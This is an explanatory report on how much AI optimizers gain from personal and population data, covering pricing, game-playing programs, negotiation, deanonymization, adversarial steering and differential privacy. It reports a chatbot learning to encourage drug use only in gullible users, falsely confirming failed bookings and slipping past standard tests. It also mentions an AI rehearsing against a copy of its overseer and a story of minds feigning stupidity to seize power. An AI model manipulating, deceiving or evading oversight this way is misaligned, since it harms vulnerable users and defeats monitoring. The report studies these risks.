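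| Whom to approach | Crossword app (Matz and colleagues) | About 12% more installations for the same money |
| What to charge | Netflix, demographic facts (Shiller) | 0.25% more profit |
| What to charge | Netflix, browsing history (Shiller) | 13% more profit |
| What to charge | ZipRecruiter (Dubé and Misra) | 19% more profit |

The best political result, Tappin and colleagues' gain of up to 70%, is larger in percentage terms than the 19% gain from personalized pricing. But the political gain came from the few people in a hundred whose opinions a video could change. A personalized price affects everyone who buys, including people who had already decided to buy, so the 19% applies to the firm's whole profit.

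Returns from additional facts about a person also seem to diminish more slowly in pricing than in politics. In the political experiments, researchers detected no gain from adding a second or ninth attribute, while Netflix could have raised its gain from personalized pricing about fiftyfold by using browsing histories instead of demographics. One likely reason is that a seller can adjust a price slightly in response to weak evidence, which a campaign can't do when choosing between a few videos.

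When a company uses personal files to choose whom to approach, their value depends on how much each approach costs. The lender gained £200 from its files because each wasted call cost £5. If a chatbot made the same calls for a penny each, calling everyone would earn £499 per 100 customers, while calling only those behind on their bills would earn £449.50. The lender would then do better to call everyone, so a rule that hid customers' debts would no longer protect anyone from the call.

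## When does an AI need to know humans in order to outplay them?

Games are the cleanest test of whether strategic capability, as opposed to skill at persuading or selling, depends on knowing people. Researchers can train one program on records of human play and another without them, then compare the results. Programs that have never seen a human move can beat the best human chess players, but similar programs have done much worse in games where a player needs allies.

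### Why a chess program can ignore its opponent

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In any finite game of this kind, each player has a strategy with the best possible guaranteed result:

guarantee = max over *x* of [ min over *y* of E(*u* | *x*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is the player's strategy, *y* is the opponent's, and *u* is the player's payoff. A minimax player works out the most damaging reply to each of her strategies, then chooses the strategy that does best against its most damaging reply. In a game that favours neither side, she doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so she needs no model of the opponent.

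In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy is to pick among the three moves at random with equal probability. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, this only breaks even on average, while always playing paper would win an average of 0.25 points per round. Information about the opponent is therefore useful, but a player can avoid losing on average without it. In chess, people make enough mistakes that a program playing soundly beats them without such information.

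*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used those estimates to choose each move. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates better matched the search's choices and the games' results.

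After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often, so a rule hiding every human game from it would have withheld little that it needed.

The method also works when players can't see everything, as in Generals.io, an online war game that hides much of the map from each player. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program trained without human games held the top of the public one-on-one rankings for two months and beat the strongest human players.

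These programs could practise without people because the rules determine exactly what follows from every move. A lender's chatbot has no such rules, since the effect of a sales pitch depends on how customers respond. A contest decided by the behaviour of machines or software is more like chess than a sale is.

### Winning from a lost position

Minimax play gives little guidance once a position is lost. If a chess program starts a game without one of its knights, a perfect opponent should beat it whatever moves it makes. To beat a human from there, the program needs information about which positions people are likely to misplay.

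Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, has versions that play with such handicaps, known as odds. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that training it on games against a program that emulates strong human players made it substantially stronger. In 2025, the version that gives up a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14 points to 2 in fast online games, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025).

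Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that a version of Leela that gives up its queen for only a knight scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against strong titled players. The organiser then gave its opponents more time. Humans may lose even when they play carefully. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament where some players who started a rook ahead lost despite accuracy scores of 90–92%.

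The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping the position tense, even if that means giving up more pieces. A contributor to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* adds, with some uncertainty, that earlier versions of the program got worse at beating people when they searched more than about 1,000 lines of play, because they found the replies a perfect opponent would use to refute their best ideas.

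Nakamura's opponent had learned how humans in general play by studying imitations of them, so a rule against holding data on Nakamura would not have helped him.

### Why allies need a shared convention

The minimax guarantee does not protect a player when several others can combine against her. Players who need to cooperate face another problem, because there may be many good ways to do so and each works only if everyone chooses the same one. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by switching alone. A driver who had practised only with copies of herself might learn either one, and would do badly in any country that used the other.

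The board game Diplomacy tests this question directly. In the version without messages, seven players fight over 34 supply centres and communicate only through their moves. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called DORA that learned the game entirely through self-play.

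The first test of DORA was a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where alliances are impossible. Top human players could practise against DORA before the 26 games that counted. DORA still won all 13 of its games as Austria, and its overall score was 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck.

The researchers also trained a copy of DORA specifically to beat the original, which stayed fixed. The copy won about 86% of its games against the full-strength DORA. So even a superhuman player can lose to an opponent that has learned its play in detail. Nobody can rehearse against a person this way, but an AI system might be able to rehearse against an automated overseer if it had a copy.

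In the seven-player game, the researchers put one program among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each should average 14.3%.

| One program | Six opponents | Score of the one program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
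| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was slightly weak when playing among programs that had learned from people, but one of those programs was almost helpless among six DORAs. Even DORAs from two separate training runs played badly together. This suggests that each program had learned conventions that outsiders didn't share, and that DORA's main problem was not general weakness.

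An AI can sometimes outplay humans in games with several players without knowing about humans. Self-play without human data was enough for superhuman play in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

### How much human games added

A year later, the same group gave a program both human data and self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a network to imitate human moves. Their new program, Diplodocus, then predicted other players by assuming that each one seeks a high value of:

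expected score − *λ* × *D*(strategy ‖ human imitation)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the second term penalizes playing unlike a human. With a large *λ* the formula predicts ordinary human play, and with a small one it predicts strong play that may look strange. Diplodocus modeled its opponents with a range of *λ* values but used a small one to choose its own moves. Earlier, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that planning with such a penalty could predict human moves as accurately as pure imitation while scoring much higher.

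The researchers then ran 200 games with 62 people, placing one program among six humans in each. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and DORA averaged 13%. Another program, trained only to play the best reply to imitated humans, averaged 23%. The margins of error are about 3 or 4 points, so Diplodocus's lead over the best-reply program could be due to chance, but its lead over DORA is large.

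This result comes close to measuring how much human data helps an optimizer in a game of alliances. Human data roughly doubled the score, though DORA, which had none, still played about as well as the average human participant.

Players were anonymous during the games, so Diplodocus couldn't use prior information about any individual. It combined knowledge of how people generally play with what it saw on the board. Despite the penalty, it did more than copy people. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it once moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which players would often see as an act of war.

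*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an AI that also conversed with the other players. It fitted its messages to its own plans and to its predictions of what they would do. It was trained on 40,408 human games containing about 12.9 million messages. Over 40 games, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents.

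Cicero's success does not seem to come from persuasive talk. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They recorded what each player planned to do before anyone spoke, then checked whether a suggestion had changed the plan. Cicero's attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for humans' attempts to persuade each other. Cicero also broke its commitments less often than humans did, but people suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans.

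Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so chance alone would have given it about 14 wins. The human players also knew that programs were taking part and became good at spotting them, which may have made them harder to persuade. Still, Cicero averaged more supply centres than human players did with each of the seven powers. Its strength seems to have come more from predicting and planning moves than from changing people's minds.

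### Partners who get in the way

In a purely cooperative game, an AI's ignorance of people hurts the people too. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains why with two small examples. In a contest, the AI chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a shared task, the AI chooses a move that will earn both players 8 points if the human responds well, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1.

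The researchers tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup and share the score. They recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a simple model to imitate them. One program then learned to cook alongside this model, while others learned only with programs like themselves. Sixty people each played with one of the programs.

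The program trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall, although its model of people was crude. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The programs trained without human data made mistakes a person would find baffling. In one kitchen, a program waited at the top pot for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, programs kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

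Later work found that practising with a wide variety of artificial partners can partly replace human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained on many conventions with 25 people in a cooking game, and reports that in one kitchen it did better than an expert human partner. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that variety can fail when a player wants to make tomato soup, as a program trained with varied partners added onions and ruined it. Its practice partners had different ways of scoring points, but none of them simply preferred tomatoes.

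### Negotiators trained on human text

All these programs learned a single game. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they already have a great deal of population knowledge, and we have no equally capable models without it for comparison. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose models played full Diplomacy, including the messages between players, without special training. Larger models did better, and OpenAI's o3 usually built a large military while staying on good terms with its neighbours. But the six opponents were copies of a small language model, so these games don't show how o3 would do against people.

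Negotiation experiments do include people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading model matched or beat trained business-school students. But leading models make elementary mistakes. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five of them bargained with one another in 15,000 negotiations. They accepted deals that left them worse off and failed to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides.

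The most direct test of whether this information helps is *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), which gave some AI negotiators the other side's preferences. The models understood these preferences accurately and early but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Withholding the preferences would therefore have done little to limit these negotiators.

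That result may not last, because the models had the information but lacked the skill to use it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts and training based on human preferences substantially improved models' bargaining, and that the models also became more aware of their opponents. Restricting information about people could therefore greatly weaken a skilled negotiator even if it has no effect on an unskilled one.

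Limiting what negotiators can say has less predictable effects. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), allowing only numerical offers barely changed how buyers and sellers divided the gains overall. But it shifted results toward buyers with some OpenAI models and toward sellers with some of Google's Gemini models.

### What withholding human data would limit

Hiding human behaviour from an AI system would limit it least in a direct contest with known rules, where it can practise against itself. It would limit the system more in bargaining and forming alliances, which depend on what other people expect. The restriction would have to cover information about how people behave in general, since neither Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy, nor Leela, which plays chess, needed files on individual opponents.

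Deception falls in between. A poker program can learn to bluff through self-play because the rules alone make bluffing profitable, but to lie convincingly in English, a program needs to know the language and have some idea of what the listener already believes. None of these experiments compared how well programs deceive people with and without human data, so this part of the argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

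The same restriction would make a system a worse partner, as the Overcooked players found. That would matter less for a system confined to science and engineering than for an assistant that works with people all day.

The protection also depends on the system needing people's cooperation. DORA did poorly against six players who followed human conventions, but the program trained on human games scored 1.1% against six DORAs. AI systems that can ally with one another may have little need to understand their human opponents.

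## Can an AI recover what was withheld from it?

Deleting a fact about someone protects her only if an optimizer can't work it out from the data it still has. Reasoning can't create information about a person that the data lack, a result that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. But the remaining data often contain much of the deleted information, and a capable model can infer it.

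The lender with two messages gained 1.6 points from knowing every customer's type. Suppose a law makes it delete that information, but a model can guess each customer's type from her chat messages with 85% accuracy. The lender would still gain 0.91 points, more than half the original benefit.

### Guessing from what people write

For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, such as age, location and income. In one made-up example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre. On the real comments, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time overall, including 86% for location, 78% for age and 62.5% for income.

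The researchers worked out the correct answers by reading the comments, using web searches and the forums' names to help. They scored only the answers they were at least "quite certain" of, and chose forums where people were likely to mention personal facts. The results therefore show how often GPT-4 matched a careful human reader, and its success rate for an average user would be lower. But GPT-4 worked about 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost, so a company could afford to do this for every customer.

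Removing the obvious clues gave limited protection. After the researchers used a commercial tool to delete the places, names, ages and numbers it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right, even though each could have been any of thousands of places. The deletions cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85% to 44% on facts people had stated plainly, but only from 78% to 64% on facts that human readers had needed some reasoning to find, because dialect and context remained.

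Knowledge about the population makes this kind of guessing easier. GPT-4 could use the hook turn as a clue only because it had learned something about Melbourne's roads. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on more text generally infer personal facts more accurately. A lender's model next year may therefore infer more about a customer from the same few sentences than this year's model can.

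Models also make mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case designed to go against stereotypes, in which six leading models misjudged an author's age and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Such errors reduce what an optimizer gains, but they don't help a customer the lender wrongly classes as desperate.

A single question can reveal something about the person asking it. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a model that saw only a user's question identified her personal attributes 55% of the time, although some of its correct guesses would have been due to chance. A model that saw her whole profile identified them every time.

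A chatbot can also ask users for information it lacks. Staab and colleagues simulated one that chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and home town. The users were also language models, instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed the facts correctly 59% of the time. The researchers did not try this on real people, for ethical reasons.

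### Putting a name to anonymous text

Companies often remove names from records and keep the rest. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could recover the names. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. AI agents with web access correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names the agents gave were right.

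Those users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most. Researchers have run a harder test on 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic published after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, and Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists. Scientists are easy to find because they describe their published research. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews and reports that 53 of them, about 4%, could be traced to a person or a small group. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 verified matches, about 3%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the true names, so all four results depend on the researchers' own checks.

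The risk grows the more a person has written. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match Reddit users' posts in one film forum to their posts in others, using only their opinions of films. They matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Requiring companies to delete old posts might therefore protect people better than only requiring them to remove names.

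Taking the name off a post about debt prevents the lender from adding it to the customer's file only until the lender can work out who wrote it.

### What other people give away

Someone who posts nothing may have friends who post a lot. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most. They estimated the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting a user's next word from earlier posts.

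They first measured the uncertainty that the earlier posts leave about the next word, *h*, in bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives the ceiling on accuracy, Π:

*h* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of words the person uses, about 5,000, and *H*(Π) is the entropy of an event with probability Π. A typical user's own posts left 6.6 bits of uncertainty, the same as a choice among about 97 equally likely words. That limits accuracy to about 54%.

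The table shows the ceilings the researchers projected for an unlimited number of friends or strangers.

| Posts used for the prediction | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strangers' | 51.2% |
| Friends' | 60.8% |
| Friends' and the user's own | 64.0% |

Friends' posts alone provided 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting a user. Posts from eight or nine friends were enough to predict her as well as her own posts did.

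The 95% is less alarming than it sounds because strangers' posts already provide 80%, since people put common words in a predictable order and discuss the same news. Only 12.8 points of the accuracy depend on knowing something about this user or her circle, and friends supply 9.6 of them, or three quarters. That share may be too high for someone who never joined Twitter, because the researchers identified each user's friends from her own posts. A lender also couldn't learn how much a person owes by predicting her next word.

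Still, one person gains little protection by refusing to share data. Friends and relatives tend to resemble that person, and they sometimes write about them directly. For example, the lender's customer might have a brother who posts about having to lend him money again. The lender also learns how to use clues from everyone else's records. If one customer in 10,000 opts out, the lender's model barely changes, and the lender can still apply it to that customer's postcode or first message.

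But if most customers refused, the lender would lose both their posts about one another and the records it learns from. A restriction that covers everyone can therefore protect each person better than her own refusal could.

### Learning by acting

An optimizer can also learn to influence people by practising on an imitation of them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate the choices people made in simple games. They then trained a second AI, the adversary, to steer the imitation, and tested the adversary on new volunteers.

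In one game, volunteers repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might hide a small reward. The adversary tried to get them to choose one particular square as often as possible. It decided where to put the rewards, but had to place exactly 25 behind each square over the game. The volunteers still chose the target square 70% of the time. Simulations suggest that the adversary did this by rewarding the target square when volunteers were likely to choose it, and putting rewards behind the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one.

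The adversary started with no information about a volunteer and adjusted to her choices as she made them, so withholding data about her beforehand would have made no difference. But it relied heavily on data about how people in general learn. In simulations, it got the imitation human to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data. Since an even split would give 50%, the human data more than tripled the effect.

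In a second game, the adversary did not even receive feedback on how each person was responding. Volunteers had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. Volunteers made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, the volunteer could hand over some money, which was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to give back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first to win the volunteer's trust, then cut its repayments and kept everything in the last round. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, used the same knowledge of people to produce fairer results.

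These games involved at most a few dollars, so they don't show that an AI could steer someone into a bad loan. But a lender that tests offers on thousands of customers collects the same kind of data on people's choices.

### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

In the squares game, everyone faced the same adversary with the same goal. An optimizer with data about individuals can instead treat most people well and harm only a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

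The researchers trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users, as a company might do with its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, in which users wanted to talk through a personal problem, book a ticket, get advice on a risky decision or discuss politics. Other models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training.

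In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded some form of bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It falsely told users that bookings had gone through when the booking system had failed, and it encouraged users who wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs.

Real people differ more than this, and many would give a low rating to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. So the researchers made only some of the users in the personal-problem conversations "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. Each conversation came with background notes like those a chatbot with a memory might keep, listing the user's name, age, job, history and character. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

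Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave well with the other 98%.

The researchers show the difference with two versions of one imaginary man, using a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users. In both versions he owns a restaurant, has been off methamphetamine for three days, and sends the same message asking whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes about him said he treated the chatbot's words as absolute truth, it told him to take the drug. When they said he was open to other ways of handling stress, it encouraged him to stay clean.

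Ordinary tests missed the harm because it was so narrowly targeted. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than before training, probably because those tests contain nothing that marks a user as gullible.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training reduced the harm only a little, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It also improved some test scores, which made the chatbot seem safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

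The same problem appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. The harm was milder than in the Williams study. Paid raters are also harder to target individually than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it and can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

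### Would deleting the notes have helped?

Williams and colleagues tested several versions of this question, but with half of the users gameable instead of 2%.

| What the chatbot could use | What it learned |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a revealing first message | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the notes |
| No notes, and a first message that revealed little | Struggled to tell users apart in one exchange, but had no trouble in two |
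| Identical openings, so only later replies differed | Harmful behaviour with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others |
| Notes that differed only in the user's favourite colour | Harmful behaviour, faster than with notes on gullibility |

In the last version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. A rule against recording that a user is gullible would not have stopped the chatbot from using the user's favourite colour instead. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning by making the safety-trained chatbot more careful.

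These tests were not repeated with 2% gameable users, so the result in that case can only be inferred. Suppose the chatbot had no notes and told users apart only as well as it did when the openings were identical. Among 1,000 users, it would encourage harm in 15 of the 20 who were gameable and in 196 of the other 980. About 13 in 14 of its harmful conversations would be with people who rate such behaviour badly. Training would discourage the behaviour unless the gameable users' ratings rose about 13 times as much as the others' fell, which is unlikely on a ten-point scale.

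Deleting the notes would probably have protected gameable users in short conversations when they made up only 2% of users, although it did little when they made up half. Without notes, the rarer a weakness is, the more often a chatbot that tries to exploit it will choose the wrong person.

This protection would weaken as the chatbot learned more about each user. If 2% of users are gameable and a good rating gains as much as a bad one loses, exploiting a user is worthwhile only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from anyone else. In the test with identical openings, the evidence from one conversation was about 3.75 times as likely to come from a gameable user (75% versus 20%). Three conversations would raise that ratio to about 53 if their evidence was independent and all pointed the same way. Preventing the chatbot from remembering past conversations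 could therefore matter as much as deleting its notes.

### How little data could be enough?

All these systems had plenty of data about people or about simulations of them. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a much stronger reasoner would need far less. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit per second. A civilization of very intelligent humans receives about four million bits in six weeks, and a similar message every ten years after that. It works out the physics of the senders' universe from these messages. The senders are slow-witted aliens who are running the humans' world as a simulation. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and gain power in the aliens' world before the aliens suspect anything.

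Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. No reasoner can expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but a little data can still reveal a lot within that limit. The answers to 33 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to single out any person on Earth, and human reasoning uses evidence much less efficiently than that.

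The blogger titotal replied to the falling-apple claim in 2023. One difficulty with the claim is that three frames can't show whether gravity weakens with distance. A superintelligence might think of general relativity, but the frames would give it little reason to prefer that theory to many others.

Human psychology would be even harder to deduce from so little. Many kinds of mind could have evolved under the same physical laws, so a system that knew all of physics would still need evidence about people to learn what frightens or flatters them. Even the humans in the story have to talk to the aliens to finish learning their psychology. Today's language models don't face this problem because they are trained on human writing.

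Yudkowsky also concedes that a bit provides no information about a quantity it has no correlation with. The mutual-information bound implies that this holds however intelligent the reasoner is. The lender's compliance officer could use this by rolling dice each morning to decide whether to read that day's chats. The chatbot could not predict which days she would skip, however well it knew her. Her list of forbidden phrases would be harder to protect, because the chatbot could guess much of it from published lending rules. A customer's debts are harder still to hide, since they affect what she buys, when she pays and what she writes.

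## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it leave untouched?

Removing details from a record protects a person only until someone links what remains to other data. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers state employees' health records without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for a list of voters in Cambridge, where the governor lived. Six people on the list had his date of birth, three were men, and only one had his zip code, so she could identify his medical records. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) attributes such failures to the lack of any formal guarantee. The agency had no way of knowing what other data people might link to the records.

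Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. Its guarantee relies on adding random noise and holds no matter what else anyone knows.

### Answering by coin toss

Randomized response, a much older survey method, shows how noise can protect people. Suppose a lender asks its customers whether they have ever missed a payment. Each customer tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Otherwise, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Customers who have missed a payment then say yes 75% of the time, and the others 25%. A yes is only weak evidence that a customer has missed a payment, because the coin may have produced it.

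The lender can still learn how common missed payments are. If a share *p* of customers have missed one, about 1/4 + *p*/2 of all customers will say yes, so if 40% say yes, about 30% have missed a payment. This estimate is typically off by about 1 percentage point with 10,000 customers and by about 9 with 100.

The definition generalizes this. An algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible outputs:

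Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

In the survey, one customer's true answer can change the probability of a yes from 25% to 75%, a factor of 3. Since e^1.1 is about 3, the survey has an ε of about 1.1.

Customers in the survey add their own noise, so even the lender never learns their true answers. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, note that technology companies such as Apple and Google use this approach for some of their data. Other organisations, including the Census Bureau, collect true answers and add noise only to what they publish. This limits what readers of the statistics can learn, but not what the organisation knows.

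### The effect on any later event

Suppose an insurer will raise a woman's premium if a published statistic falls within a certain range. If *S* is that range, the increase is at most e^ε times as likely as it would be if her data had been different. The same limit applies to any event that follows from the output, including harms nobody has thought of. Further processing can't weaken this limit unless someone goes back to the raw data, so even an AI that reasons better than today's models can't undo the noise.

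| ε | Largest factor | A harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance becomes at most | Ceiling on an optimizer's gain (share of payoff range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 22,000 | Almost certain | 0.9999 |

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains the scale of ε using a test for whether a dataset includes a particular person. If the test wrongly flags 5% of people who are not in the data, it can correctly flag at most about 8% of those who are when ε is 0.5, and about 13% when ε is 1. When ε is 3, this limit is almost meaningless.

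All of these limits are relative, but Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024) point out in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* that people usually care about absolute risk, and that a large relative increase may not matter if the original risk was tiny. They also warn that protecting one dataset may achieve little if a health insurer can buy good estimates of the same facts from data brokers.

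### A ceiling on the optimizer's gain

The last column of the table follows from the definition. Suppose a customer releases her record once, with noise that satisfies ε-differential privacy. Let *S* be the set of all outputs that are more likely with her record than with some other record. Let *a* be the probability of *S* with her record and *b* its probability with the other.

The definition requires *a* ≤ e^ε × *b*. It also applies to the outputs outside *S*, with the two records exchanged, so 1 − *b* ≤ e^ε × (1 − *a*). The largest difference between *a* and *b* that satisfies both conditions is:

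*a* − *b* = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

If payoffs run from 0 to 1, replacing the output from her record with one from someone else's changes an optimizer's average payoff by at most this amount. By the same shuffling argument as for the mutual-information bound, seeing the noisy record can raise the optimizer's average payoff by at most this share of the payoff range.

For the coin-toss survey, the ceiling is 0.5. Suppose the lender's customers use the same method to report whether they worry about monthly bills or need cash at once. The lender then has a guess about each customer that is right 75% of the time. As in the earlier example, this adds 0.45 points, which is below the ceiling of 3 points (half of the 6-point range).

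A lower ε could make the report worthless to this lender, which gains nothing from guesses that are right less than about 65% of the time. If ε is below about 0.63, a coin-toss report can't be right more often than that.

The ceiling holds only if payoffs have a fixed range and the noise does not depend on anything else the optimizer knows. If the lender already holds a file on the customer, the ceiling limits only what the noisy release adds to that file. The ε must also cover replacing one record with another. Under definitions that cover only adding or removing a record, a replacement counts as two steps, which doubles ε.

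The differential-privacy bound holds for each person, while the mutual-information bound is an average over people. This difference matters to the one customer in a thousand who has begun to lose her memory. If all the customers reported their memory problems by coin toss, a fraudster would have a 75% chance of seeing a yes from her, but he would also see a yes from about 250 of the other 999.

### The smoker who never took part

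Differential privacy does not prevent others from using a study's general findings to infer things about a person. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the Cancer Prevention Study, a large study that followed volunteers until 1972 and helped establish that smoking causes cancer. An insurer can infer from this finding that a chain smoker born after 1972 has a much higher risk of lung cancer, and charge her more. She may resent this, but the study can't have breached her privacy, because it never had her data.

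A smoker who did take part is in almost the same position. Differential privacy limits how much the published result would change if her record were different, not how much running the study affects her. Suppose a study of 100,000 smokers publishes how many developed lung cancer, with enough noise for an ε of 0.1. The standard method changes the count by an average of 10 people, or 0.01% of the smokers. The insurer still learns almost exactly how dangerous smoking is, and her own record makes hardly any difference to her premium.

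Persuasion depends mostly on the same kind of general knowledge. In the largest trials of political chatbots, stored personal data accounted for only about a twentieth of the effect. A lender could also use noisy statistics to learn which sales pitch works best. If it tries a pitch on 1,000 customers and about 70 take the loan, noise with an ε of 1 changes the count by an average of one customer, or 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone makes the acceptance rate uncertain by about 0.8 points.

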